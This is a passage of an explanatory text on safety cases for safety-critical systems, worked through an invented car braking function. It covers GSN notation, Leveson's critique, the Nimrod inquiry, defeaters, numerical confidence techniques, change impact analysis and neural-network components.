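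A strong prior would make the claim easier to support. Zhao and colleagues show that 69 million miles without a death are enough for an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. But 90% confidence in a hundredfold reduction in deaths would be hard to defend, because Waymo's rate of serious crashes, including those that other drivers caused, is about one-twentieth of the human benchmark. If one crash were fatal, the same formula would require about 1.6 billion miles. That figure is very pessimistic because the least favourable prior assumes that a good car would almost never have a fatal crash, so a single death becomes strong evidence that the car is not good.

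The large fall in serious crashes makes a fall in deaths likely but does not prove it, because a rare fault that causes few minor crashes could still kill people at high speed. By Kalra and Paddock's method, showing from deaths alone that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles of driving. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would need more than 20 years to cover that distance.

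## How safety cases connect evidence to claims

By the end of development, the supplier of the braking function has a fault tree, a proof about the code, test results and some hours on the road. Each supports a different statement about the car, but none alone shows that the car is safe. A safety case is the argument that connects them. It states the claims the supplier wants the assessor to accept, presents the evidence, and explains why the evidence supports those claims.

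The traceability record links hazard H-2, hard braking on a clear road, to tests T-88 and T-89, but it does not include the reasons why passing these two tests is enough.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice of writing safety cases to inquiries into disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. ISO 26262 and EN 50129 now require car and railway suppliers to write them, and developers of general-purpose AI models have begun to do so too.

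### Claims, arguments and evidence

Most methods build on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s described the parts of an everyday argument. Suppose the software has passed 40 tests of requirement SW-31 (the data), and the supplier concludes that it satisfies SW-31 (the claim). The warrant is the reason the data support the claim, perhaps that the tests cover every kind of input the requirement distinguishes. A review of the test plan could back up the warrant. A qualifier gives the strength of the claim, and a rebuttal describes circumstances in which the claim would be false, such as sensor readings that arrive late.

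Engineers usually write safety cases in one of two notations. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the British consultancy Adelard, has the three elements in its name. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, is a diagram with more kinds of element:

| Element | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that needs support | The car does not brake hard on a clear road |
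| Strategy | The way a goal breaks down into smaller goals | Deal with each cause in turn |
| Context | A definition or a limit on the claim | Public roads, up to 130 km/h |
| Assumption | A statement the case relies on without arguing for it | The hazard log is complete |
| Justification | The reason a goal or strategy is acceptable | ISO 26262 sets this failure rate for ASIL D |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The fault tree |

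To build the diagram, the supplier states a goal, defines its terms, chooses a strategy and writes the smaller goals that follow from it. The supplier repeats these steps for each smaller goal until evidence can support it directly.

### A small safety case for the braking function

This case uses the evidence from earlier stages and adds an invented road trial:

```
G1  The braking function is acceptably safe in this car
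    C1  Operating conditions: public roads, up to 130 km/h
    C2  "Acceptably safe": the car meets the safety goal for each hazard
    A1  The hazard log is complete
    S1  Argue over each hazard in the log
    ├─ G2  The car brakes for obstacles (H-1)
    │      [argued separately]
    └─ G3  The car does not brake hard on a clear road (H-2)
           S2  Argue over each cause
           ├─ G4  Hardware faults cause it less than once in 10⁸ hours
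           │      Sn1  Fault tree: 6.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour
           ├─ G5  The software requests full braking only after
           │      three agreements in a row
           │      Sn2  Proof about the counter
           │      Sn3  Results of tests T-88 and T-89
           └─ G6  Working sensors do not both report an obstacle
                  that is not there
                  Sn4  20,000 km of road trials, no false braking
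```

When several lines lead down from a goal, the goal depends on all of them, so strong evidence for G4 cannot make up for weak evidence for G6, which has the weakest evidence here. At an average of 50 km/h, 20,000 kilometres is only 400 hours of driving. With no false braking in 400 hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/400, or 0.0075 per hour, which is 750,000 times the rate the supplier allows for hardware faults. At the upper bound, a million cars each driven 300 hours a year would brake falsely more than two million times a year.

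Someone reading the fault tree and the trial report separately could easily miss this gap, because each looks sound by itself. The supplier could narrow the gap by installing the function in cars already on sale, without letting it control the brakes, and recording when it would have braked.

Assumption A1 is also a weak point, because nothing in the diagram supports it.

### Arguments, models and templates

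Of the studies in Nair and colleagues' 2014 review that described a way of structuring evidence, 92% used arguments, 5% used models and 3% used templates.

In an argument, the supplier files the track log under the claim it supports. In a model, the log is an entry of a defined type, such as "test result", and software can check that every entry of that type is linked to a requirement. In a template, the log goes into a fixed section of a report, such as the safety management report in the railway template. Models and templates make it easy to see what is missing, but the supplier needs an argument to explain why the evidence is enough.

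The 92% figure comes from a search that favoured papers about safety cases, and it is weak evidence about industry practice. In industry, a supplier following DO-178C organises evidence by the standard's own objectives and documents.

### The argument inside DO-178C

DO-178C does not ask for a safety case, but its objectives make sense only as part of an argument. Holloway and Graydon wrote that argument out in a notation close to GSN. For level D software, it has this form:

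- **Conclusion:** The software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety.
- **Premises:** The high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements, and the executable code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements.
- **Warrant:** Software that correctly implements its requirements is safe enough.
- **Assumption:** A separate safety process has made sure that the requirements include everything safety needs.

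The argument about planning, quality assurance and version control is separate, and gives reasons for confidence in this one.

Software can be correct but unsafe, as MCAS showed, so the warrant depends entirely on the assumption. Holloway and Graydon remark that some critics of the standard seem unaware of how much it relies on the separate safety process.

Where DO-178C gives no reason for its objectives, the reconstructed warrant contains none either. At level D, the supplier must show that the high-level requirements are accurate, consistent, traceable and compliant with the system requirements. The warrant is only an assertion that these properties are sufficient. The committee behind the standard had tried to write a full rationale. Its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they did not agree on why.

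The reconstruction makes prescriptive standards look more like safety cases, since both depend on an argument. A committee settled most of DO-178C's argument in advance for every aircraft, whereas a supplier writing a safety case has to make the argument for a particular product. This takes more work but can address dangers peculiar to that product. Holloway and Graydon thought it feasible to create an alternative to DO-178C based entirely on safety cases. They also concluded that judging whether the standard's detailed arguments are adequate requires the specifics of a project.

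### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, began studying safety cases after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, when many people wanted the United States to adopt them for offshore drilling. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) started a long dispute. Leveson (2014) summarised her objections on a mailing list for safety engineers, in a thread called *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*:

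- **Confirmation bias.** People tend to notice evidence for what they already believe. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for signs that it is, and reviewers have the same bias. Leveson said that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect.
- **Expertise.** If suppliers can choose any argument, the regulator has to understand every possible method. A European regulator told Leveson that the systems in his industry had become too complex to understand in detail, so his agency accepted probability calculations instead. He could not explain how it would know whether the calculations were reasonable.
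- **Staff.** Norway had about 100 specialists checking 105 offshore installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.
- **Results.** Few objective studies had compared safety cases with other approaches, and civil aviation had achieved one of the best safety records with prescriptive rules.

Leveson also reported that some American companies favoured safety cases because they hoped to escape existing procedures. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists other researchers' complaints, including poor treatment of uncertainty and a lack of guidance on writing good arguments.

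### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The judge Charles Haddon-Cave, who had led the official inquiry as a barrister, later described the cause as fuel leaking onto hot pipes. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the crew could not reach the fire and that part of the fuselage had no automatic fire suppression.

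BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence drew up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the inquiry's report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers.

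The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This was a weak proven-in-use argument. As Haddon-Cave pointed out in a speech to the *Piper 25* conference, the fleet had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. By the time of the accident, the aircraft were also older, harder to maintain and in heavier use.

The review also warned that a GSN diagram with "acceptably safe" at the top could lead its authors to argue for a conclusion they had already reached. It criticised consultants for producing charts that could be yards long.

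MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* goes too far in presenting Nimrod as a case against the method itself. It says that the inquiry named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident, but Haddon-Cave also concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft. The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave's statement of December 2009. Nimrod is good evidence that a safety case can be useless even when it is expensive and prepared with independent advice. It cannot show whether a list of prescribed checks would have found the hot pipes.

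### Replies to the critics

Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. In *Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore safety regime as a regulator, replied that she gave no source for this and that published North Sea data did not support it. Comparing accident rates in offshore oil and passenger aviation would prove little anyway, because the two are dangerous in different ways. Leveson used similar reasoning against people who credited Britain's low accident rates to safety cases.

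Wilkinson agreed that confirmation bias was a danger, and said Britain and Australia therefore relied on rigorous challenge from a capable regulator. This supports Leveson's point about staff. A country that cannot pay for such a regulator should expect less benefit from safety cases.

The two sides also disagreed about whether prescriptive rules avoid the bias. Leveson argued that they do, because a supplier following a required process does not select which information to submit. Peter Ladkin (2014), a safety researcher at Bielefeld, asked on the same list why the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation would not have the same bias. Leveson is right that a fixed process makes it harder to leave out awkward evidence, but people still make judgments within each step. Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions, for example, was consistent with FAA guidance but turned out to be wrong.

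*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) says research has shown that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. Suppliers who must still write one need a way to limit the bias.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety case. Hawkins distinguishes rebuttal, which is evidence that a claim is false, from undercutting, which is a reason to doubt the connection between the claim and its support. A test car braking hard under an empty bridge would rebut G6. If all the road trials took place in a region without bridges, that would undercut the evidence for G6, though the claim could still be true.

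Under Hawkins's method, engineers look for serious defeaters to each layer of the argument before they write the next. They start early so that they can still change the design. In his insulin pump example, the hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The search for defeaters also identifies allergic reactions to the pump's materials, which earlier pumps had caused.

Hawkins gives five ways to respond to a defeater. In the braking case, the engineers might use them like this:

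| Part of the case | Defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Proof (Sn2) | Another module might change the counter | Rebut it: static analysis shows that no other module writes to the counter |
| Causes of false braking (S2) | The parking assistant can also request hard braking | Change the case: add this cause and evidence about it |
| Hazard log (A1) | The team may have missed a hazard | Give reasons for confidence: who carried out the HAZOP, and who reviewed it |
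| Operating conditions (C1) | A garage may replace the windscreen and misalign the laser | Add an operational argument: garages recalibrate the laser, and audits check that they do |
| Road trials (Sn4) | Rare objects may fool both sensors | Monitor cars in service for false braking |

Hawkins recommends keeping answered defeaters on record, but out of the main diagram. A reader can then check that the engineers considered the problem without searching through a huge chart. He also wants arguments about staff and procedures kept separate from the argument about risk, so that pages on the engineers' qualifications do not hide a missing hazard.

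Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in 2020, goes further by making defeaters part of the test for whether a case is complete. The supplier must search for them thoroughly and may accept a claim only if no significant defeater remains unanswered. The supplier must also state explicitly why the smaller claims at each step are enough to support the larger one. To infer G3 from G4, G5 and G6, the supplier would have to state that hardware faults, software errors and mistaken sensors are the only causes of hard braking on a clear road. An engineer who read that statement would have a good chance of noticing that it omits the parking assistant.

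These methods are a sensible way to counter confirmation bias, because they require the people who wrote an argument to look for faults in it. They cannot remove the bias, since those people may overlook the same things they missed when writing. Hawkins therefore adds an independent review.

### Fallacies and defeaters in published cases

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched two decades of literature for safety cases with explicit defeaters. They often found partial cases with no defeaters at all. Including their own work on small drones, they ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, and sorted the defeaters into seven categories:

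| Category | Claim about a drone | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The battery is healthy because it has never had a fault | An absence of recorded faults does not show that it is healthy |
| Context | The battery will last for the flight | The wind is stronger than expected |
| Validity of evidence | The wind is within the drone's limits | The tests behind the limits left out turbulence |
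| Requirements | The ground station will keep control | The diagnostics do not check the communications system |
| Structure | The ground station will keep control | The transmitter fails and has no backup |
| Adversaries | The ground station will keep control | Someone jams the signal |
| Uncertainty | The drone will avoid obstacles | Random turbulence prevents it from avoiding one |

William Greenwell and colleagues published the list of logical fallacies in 2006. It includes circular arguments, such as "the battery won't fail if the battery works correctly", and the assumption that a whole system works because one part does.

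If a drone's last 100 flights had no problems, that is evidence of its safety. Provided conditions stay the same, those flights put a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the chance of failure per flight, though they don't justify claiming a much lower rate. One example from Gohar and colleagues is therefore misleading, because they call it the gambler's fallacy to conclude from 100 such flights that a drone is safe.

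The taxonomy is useful as a checklist, but the sample is too small and too dependent on published examples to show how common each problem is. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so nobody can say what share of them contain serious errors.

### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Supporters and critics of safety cases agree that the evidence for their value is limited. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, all from York, where GSN originated, call it "poor" in *Safety Cases* (2020). The main study they found, which relied on published literature and interviews, collected seven claims, including that safety cases organise information better than conventional methods and offer an efficient route to certification. Habli and colleagues consider these claims too broad to test easily.

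A 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, cited by Wilkinson, found good support for the view that Britain's safety case rules had improved how organisations identified and controlled hazards. Some organisations had never before examined their operations so systematically. Opinions on safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. These findings are mostly perceptions and do not show how many accidents the rules prevented.

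Accident counts are unlikely to show whether safety cases reduce risk, because major accidents are rare. Suppose a country has 100 oil platforms, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year. It would average three disasters every 30 years. If safety cases halved the risk, the average would fall to 1.5, but there would still be a 19% chance of three or more in that time. Ordinary workplace injuries are more frequent, but Wilkinson points out that they do not correlate with the risk of a major explosion.

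A controlled experiment would also be difficult, because few companies would pay to certify the same system twice by different methods. Habli and colleagues suggest observing engineers at work and comparing rival explanations of what safety cases do for them. They allow that the effect may be negative, since a safety case takes time and money from other safety work. Researchers could observe, for example, whether writing the braking case made an engineer notice the bridge problem, and whether it took two months away from road trials.

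### Language models as authors and reviewers

Language models could reduce the work of writing a safety case. In 2024, Mithila Sivakumar and colleagues had GPT-4 generate safety cases in GSN and compared them with existing ones. They judged GPT-4's arguments moderately accurate and reasonable. But similarity to an existing case is a limited test, because the existing case may be wrong.

Gohar and colleagues used language models to look for defeaters instead. Their 2024 tool, CoDefeater, found both known defeaters and plausible new ones in initial tests on two systems. By 2025, they considered the approach promising but said such tools covered only some kinds of defeater, sometimes invented facts and still depended on human judgment. These experiments used models that are now more than two years old, so current models can probably do better.

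Using a model to find defeaters is safer than using it to draft the case. An engineer can reject a nonsensical defeater in a few minutes, but a convincing argument based on a test that never took place may reach the assessor. Using the same model for both jobs would also recreate the problem of programmers who work independently but make the same mistakes. A model that leaves the parking assistant out of the argument may also miss the omission when it reviews the draft.

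## How assessors judge evidence and keep it current

An assessor of the braking function's safety case has to decide how far to trust each item of evidence and whether the items together are enough. That judgment can go out of date, because some of the evidence may no longer apply if an engineer changes a line of code or the carmaker starts selling the car in another country.

### Four families of assessment technique

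In their 2014 review, Nair and colleagues found techniques for assessing evidence in 105 of the 218 studies and sorted the techniques into four families. The table shows how an assessor could apply each family to one item from the braking safety case, the report on 20,000 kilometres of road trials without false braking. The results are invented.

| Family | Share | What the assessor does | Result for the road trials |
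|---|---|---|---|
| Qualitative | 68% | Reasons in words about how well the evidence supports the claim, and may grade it | Weak support, because 400 hours is very little driving |
| Checklists | 16% | Answers a fixed list of questions | Right software version: yes. Every braking event recorded: yes. Metal bridges on the route: no. |
| Quantitative | 10% | Gives the evidence a number and combines it with others | 60% confidence in the claim |
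| Logic-based | 6% | Has a computer check formal rules about the records | Pass, because the report names a requirement and a software version |

The shares add up to 100% even though some studies used more than one type of technique, so they may be shares of mentions rather than of studies.

Most qualitative assessment consists of arguments like those in a safety case. One scheme adds four grades of evidence: "supportive", "persuasive", "compelling" and "incontrovertible". Assessors also use checklists, one of which has 305 questions. The review found Bayesian networks more often than any other quantitative technique. In a simpler quantitative technique, an expert at the company weights each item, and a formula combines the weighted items into an accept-or-reject verdict.

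Logic-based techniques are good at finding gaps in the records, such as a test result with no link to a requirement, but they cannot show whether the evidence is strong. For example, a report on trials around an empty car park would satisfy the rule in the table just as well as one on trials across Europe.

Few of these techniques have much practical support. Argumentation appeared in 18 studies whose methods had been tried in a realistic setting, plain checklists in seven and Bayesian networks in two. Six techniques, including the four-grade scheme, appeared in no such study. The reviewers did not count expert judgement as a technique because they held that an expert's opinion is credible only if the expert gives reasons.

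### When two pieces of evidence share a flaw

Bayes' theorem gives the confidence an assessor should have in a claim after seeing new evidence. Suppose the assessor is 80% confident that the braking function is sound, meaning that it never brakes hard on a clear road. A sound function always passes the track tests, and a faulty one passes them 10% of the time. If the function passes, the assessor's confidence becomes:

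(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.976

The function then also passes a set of simulations, which miss 10% of faulty functions too. If the two methods miss faults independently, only 1% of faulty functions pass both. The effect is easier to see with 1,000 functions, of which 800 are sound:

| Evidence | Sound functions left | Faulty functions left | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 80% |
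| Track tests | 800 | 20 | 97.6% |
| Track tests and independent simulations | 800 | 2 | 99.75% |
| Track tests and simulations with a shared flaw | 800 | 10.5 | 98.7% |

In the last row, the team wrote both the track tests and the simulations from one list of traffic situations that omitted metal bridges. Ten of the 200 faulty functions brake falsely only under these bridges, so both methods miss all ten. Each method also misses 10 of the other 190, which keeps its overall miss rate at 10%. If those misses are independent, both methods miss an average of about 0.5 of these 190 functions (10 × 10/190).

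Each method by itself is as good as before, but the remaining doubt is five times as large. An assessor who required 99% confidence and assumed independence would wrongly accept the function. A few drives under bridges would help more than further tests from the same list. The ten functions with the bridge fault would pass all of those tests, so confidence could never exceed 800/810, or 98.8%.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, discuss how tests can miss an error in the specification. Programmers write the software from the specification, and testers derive the expected results from it. An error in it can therefore make both wrong in the same way, and the tests will pass. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of which probabilities depend on which others, can represent this. Somebody has to identify the dependencies, because the safety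 case does not show them and no tool can derive the network from it. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the probabilities in their example were "plucked from the air", and consider the relationships more important than the values.

### Objections to numerical confidence

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 ways of calculating confidence in a safety argument. For nine, they found a case in which the technique gives an implausible answer.

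Graydon and Holloway found that good evidence could hide bad evidence in six techniques. One of their examples had 21 hazards, all with good evidence, and the technique scored the overall safety claim at 0.801 out of 1. They then replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that strongly suggested the hazard was still present. The score fell only to 0.765, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable.

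They next merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The score dropped to 0.079. Conversely, a supplier could improve a poor score by splitting hazards into smaller ones.

With another technique, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4% when confidence that the engineers had found all the hazards fell from 99.9% to 0.1%.

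A third technique, which Nair and de la Vara helped to develop, scores a hazard log partly on whether there is information about the competence of the people who wrote it. A log could earn full marks on this criterion even if the information showed that those people were incompetent.

Assessors also lack the inputs they need to calculate confidence. Engineers have failure rates for relays, but nobody has comparable figures for how strongly a code review supports a claim about software. Few of the papers specify how much confidence is enough, so an assessor who calculates 80% confidence cannot tell whether the system has passed.

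Little evidence supported the techniques. In the only experiment, 31 master's students judged arguments on a five-point scale. One technique's answers differed from the students' by about as much as the students' own answers differed when they judged the same argument twice. That is encouraging, but the researchers tuned and tested the technique on the same data. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, although they had only seen a presentation about it.

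These objections are strong enough to rule out using any of the 12 techniques as the main reason to release a system. They do not show that unaided judgement is better, because Graydon and Holloway did not compare it with the techniques. Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a technique, and suggest testing whether different analysts get similar results and whether systems with low scores have more accidents. They argue against using numbers in the meantime because readers may trust a precise figure more than a verbal opinion based on equally little evidence.

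### Replies from newer methods

Bloomfield and Rushby maintain that their latest method avoids these counterexamples. The method is part of Assurance 2.0, so engineers calculate confidence only after they have checked the logic of the safety case and answered every significant defeater. The case with bad evidence about one of its 21 hazards would fail these checks before a good average could obscure the problem.

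The method also uses different formulas for different relationships between claims. Bloomfield and Rushby apply them to three claims with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| Relationship between the three claims | Calculation | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and they may depend on one another in any way | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
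| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
| All address the same concerns and overlap completely | Highest value | 0.9 |
| All address the same concerns in independent ways | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 |

They used to recommend the first two formulas for every step of an argument, but stopped because the result for the top claim was always very low.

The table is useful because it makes the assessor state how the claims relate. It also shows how much the result depends on that choice, since the same three numbers can give anything from 0.55 to 0.997. The averaging formula can still hide a low figure for one hazard. With 20 hazards at 95% and one at 5%, all equally important, it gives 90.7%. The logical check protects the method from this counterexample, and the arithmetic adds little to the decision to accept a system. Bloomfield and Rushby seem to accept this,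 because logic and defeaters remain their main criteria. They recommend using the numbers to compare cost with confidence and to find the weaker parts of an argument.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, update confidence while a system is running. Subjective logic splits an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* observations for the claim and *s* against it:

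- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

One success and one failure give an uncertainty of 0.5, while a hundred of each give 0.01. The success rate is 50% in both cases, so that figure alone would not distinguish almost no evidence from plenty of mixed evidence.

Their example is a neural network that detects traffic cones. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then add some uncertainty by hand, in case the test data are poor. In simulated driving, a monitor checks ten camera frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. Belief rises slowly while there are no violations, but each violation immediately turns some of it into disbelief, so a long good record is less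 likely to mask a new failure.

Herd and colleagues do not discuss Graydon and Holloway's critique, and parts of it still apply to their method. They do not test whether their confidence values predict safety, and they leave users to choose the level of disbelief that should trigger action. They also assume that each group of ten frames is independent of the others, although a cone behind a parked lorry may stay hidden for several groups. They leave extending the method to dependent groups for future work.

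A more basic problem is that 0.956 is roughly the share of cones the network detected, not the probability that the network is good enough. If the safety requirement were to detect 99% of cones, the same test would make it almost certain that the network fails the requirement, but the belief would still be 0.956.

### What practitioners use

Nair, de la Vara and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence Management for Compliance of Critical Systems with Safety Standards*, surveyed 52 practitioners from 15 countries and 11 application domains. Their answers differ from the picture in the research literature:

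| | Emphasis in the 2014 review | Practitioners' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Causes of hazards and risk analysis results | Verification and validation results, requirements and design specifications |
| Structure | Arguments, often as diagrams | Text more often than diagrams |
| Assessment | Arguments | Checklists and expert judgement |

Some of the contrast comes from how the review counted evidence. It split test results into 13 types, which made each look rare, and its rules excluded expert judgement on its own. Also, a company that prefers text may still be writing safety cases, since a written argument is text.

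The difference in assessment is probably real, however. Practitioners use checklists frequently, but checklists account for only 16% of the techniques in the literature. The survey concluded that researchers had put significant effort into techniques that industry had hardly adopted. This is consistent with Graydon and Holloway's finding that little evidence supported the numerical techniques, since a company has no reason to replace a familiar checklist with a calculation that nobody has shown to work.

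The survey is too small to compare industries, with an average of fewer than five respondents in each. Respondents mostly checked by hand whether the evidence was complete, and also worked out by hand what a change would affect. In an earlier report on the same survey, *Management of Evidence for Compliance With Safety Standards*, Nair, de la Vara and colleagues (2013) warn that so much manual work can be costly and lead to errors.

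### Change impact analysis step by step

Change impact analysis means working out what a change could affect before making it. For safety evidence, this means identifying which items the supplier must add, revise or withdraw. Most safety standards require the analysis but give only general guidance on how to do it.

Suppose the two sensors of the braking function too often disagree about real pedestrians, so the engineers want to relax the tolerance between their distances from 2 to 3 metres. The analysis could go as follows:

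1. **Describe the change.** The engineers record the old and new values and the reason.
2. **Find the items it affects directly.** The traceability record leads from the tolerance to requirement SW-31, design element D-9, two lines of code, and tests T-88 and T-89.
3. **Follow the indirect effects.** The proof about the counter concerns the same code. The fault tree and the road trials support the same goal, that the car does not brake hard on a clear road.
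4. **Decide which items the change really affects.** Some will turn out to be false positives, meaning that they looked affected but are still valid.
5. **Repair the evidence.** The team revises documents, repeats tests and withdraws results that no longer apply.
6. **Update the safety case.** The team also records why it left other items alone, so that the assessor can check those decisions.

The fourth step needs the most judgement. For this change, the engineers might decide:

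| Item | Affected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement SW-31 | Yes | It specifies 2 metres |
| Design element D-9 | No | It describes how to count agreements, without the tolerance |
| Test T-88 | Yes | It uses readings 2.5 metres apart as an example of disagreement |
| Proof about the counter | No | It holds for any definition of agreement |
| Fault tree | No | It already assumes that two faulty sensors always agree |
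| Road trials | Yes | The sensors may now agree about a bridge that they used to place 2.5 metres apart |

Without an analysis, the team might repeat everything, or repeat only the two tests in the traceability record and overlook the road trials. The second mistake is more dangerous because the safety case would still cite 20,000 kilometres without false braking, which the car drove under the earlier, stricter rule. If the team kept the sensor recordings, it could run them through the new code instead of driving the whole distance again.

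A change outside the software can also invalidate its evidence. Ariane 5's new trajectory invalidated the old evidence for a reused routine, even though the routine itself had not changed. De la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016), in *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*, give the Ariane 5 accident as a classic example of inadequate impact analysis.

### How companies handle changes

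De la Vara and colleagues surveyed people who had carried out, checked or requested this kind of analysis. They advertised in LinkedIn groups and on two mailing lists between November 2013 and January 2014, and contacted practitioners they knew. They kept 97 of the 129 responses. These respondents came from 16 application domains and 28 countries, and together had worked with 47 safety standards.

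Respondents had most often analysed changes to a new system during its development. System specifications were the most frequent starting point. More respondents than the researchers expected had also done an analysis to recertify an existing system under a different standard or for a different industry. Little research deals with this, although the cost of recertification is one of the main things that discourage companies from modifying their systems.

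The work was most often fully manual, and the most frequent complaint was insufficient tool support. No respondent named a commercial tool that handled every type of evidence. De la Vara and colleagues also concluded that companies should probably manage changes to their safety cases better. These findings support the results of the survey of 52 practitioners, but the two studies are only partly independent because the researchers invited some of the same people to both.

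Better tools may help less than the complaints suggest. *Survey on Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis in Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2014), a longer account of the results, reports that neither experience nor automation seemed to do much to prevent problems. The survey cannot establish why. Companies with the most complicated products may be the most likely to automate, or a tool may just search a poor set of links faster. If nobody has linked the road trials to the tolerance, a tool that relies on links will not find them.

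### Keeping the safety case up to date

Under ISO 26262 and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, the supplier is expected to analyse the impact of a change and then update the safety case. In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima (2021) reviewed research on automating this work. They found 26 approaches in 65 papers from 2000 to 2020, and reported that companies still did it by hand.

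Fifteen of the 26 approaches identify the parts of a safety case that a change affects directly, but not the claims further up that depend on them. For the new tolerance, such a tool might flag test T-88 but not the goal that the test supports. Most approaches also flag items that the change doesn't affect, because they treat every linked item as suspect. Each false positive wastes some of an engineer's time, and hundreds of them could make it easy to dismiss a correct flag.

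Nine approaches give no guidance on how to repair the safety case. Seven recommend repeating the verification but do not explain what to do if the new result is bad. Guidance would matter most then, because the supplier may have to withdraw a claim or redesign the function. Only two approaches quantify how much a change matters. One gives no details of the calculation, and the other works only for hardware failure rates.

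The most serious gap concerns operating conditions. Cârlan and colleagues found no approach that handles changes in the assumptions about where and how people will use the system. Suppose the carmaker starts selling the car in a country with many low metal bridges. The code, requirements and test results stay the same, so a tool that looks for modified files won't detect the change. An engineer has to review every argument that depends on assumptions about the old roads.

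The cost of keeping evidence current can discourage improvements. Cârlan and colleagues repeat an estimate that changing one line of avionics code costs about $1 million and takes about a year, but the estimate comes from a software-security company's website and is weak support for a general figure. Even a much smaller cost would be a problem for a product that changes every month. Some regulators now approve certain updates to learned components in advance, so the supplier doesn't need a new application for each one. The supplier still has to show that every update stays within the approved limits.

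## Which evidence a learned component cannot supply

In the newer braking function, a camera sends images to a neural network, which outputs the locations where it detects pedestrians. Programmers still write the code that decides when to brake. The network is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data. Much of the usual safety evidence rests on the assumption that a person determined that behaviour.

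### How training produces behaviour

A neural network is a very long formula. It takes in numbers, here the brightness of each pixel, and passes them through layers of small calculations called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. Engineers choose the layers and the fixed function. Training sets the weights, and a detector may have millions of them:

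1. People collect images and label the ones that contain pedestrians.
2. The network starts with random weights and gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for "pedestrian".
3. A loss function turns the error into a number. For an image with a pedestrian, a common choice is −ln(score), which is 0.05 for a score of 0.95 and 3.0 for a score of 0.05.
4. The training program calculates how each weight affects the loss and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Then it returns to step 2.

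A single neuron with one weight is enough to show step 4. Suppose the input is 2, the weight is 0.1, the constant is 0, and the fixed function is 1/(1 + e^(−total)). For an image with a pedestrian, the slope of the loss is (score − 1) × input, or (0.55 − 1) × 2 = −0.90. A negative slope means that a larger weight reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the weight therefore rises by 0.09:

| | Before | After |
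|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Score | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Loss | 0.60 | 0.52 |

An assessor who wonders why the hand-written function requires the sensors to agree three times can look for the reason in the design documents. The only justification for the new weight, 0.19, is that it reduced the loss, and no line or formula in the finished network states what a pedestrian is.

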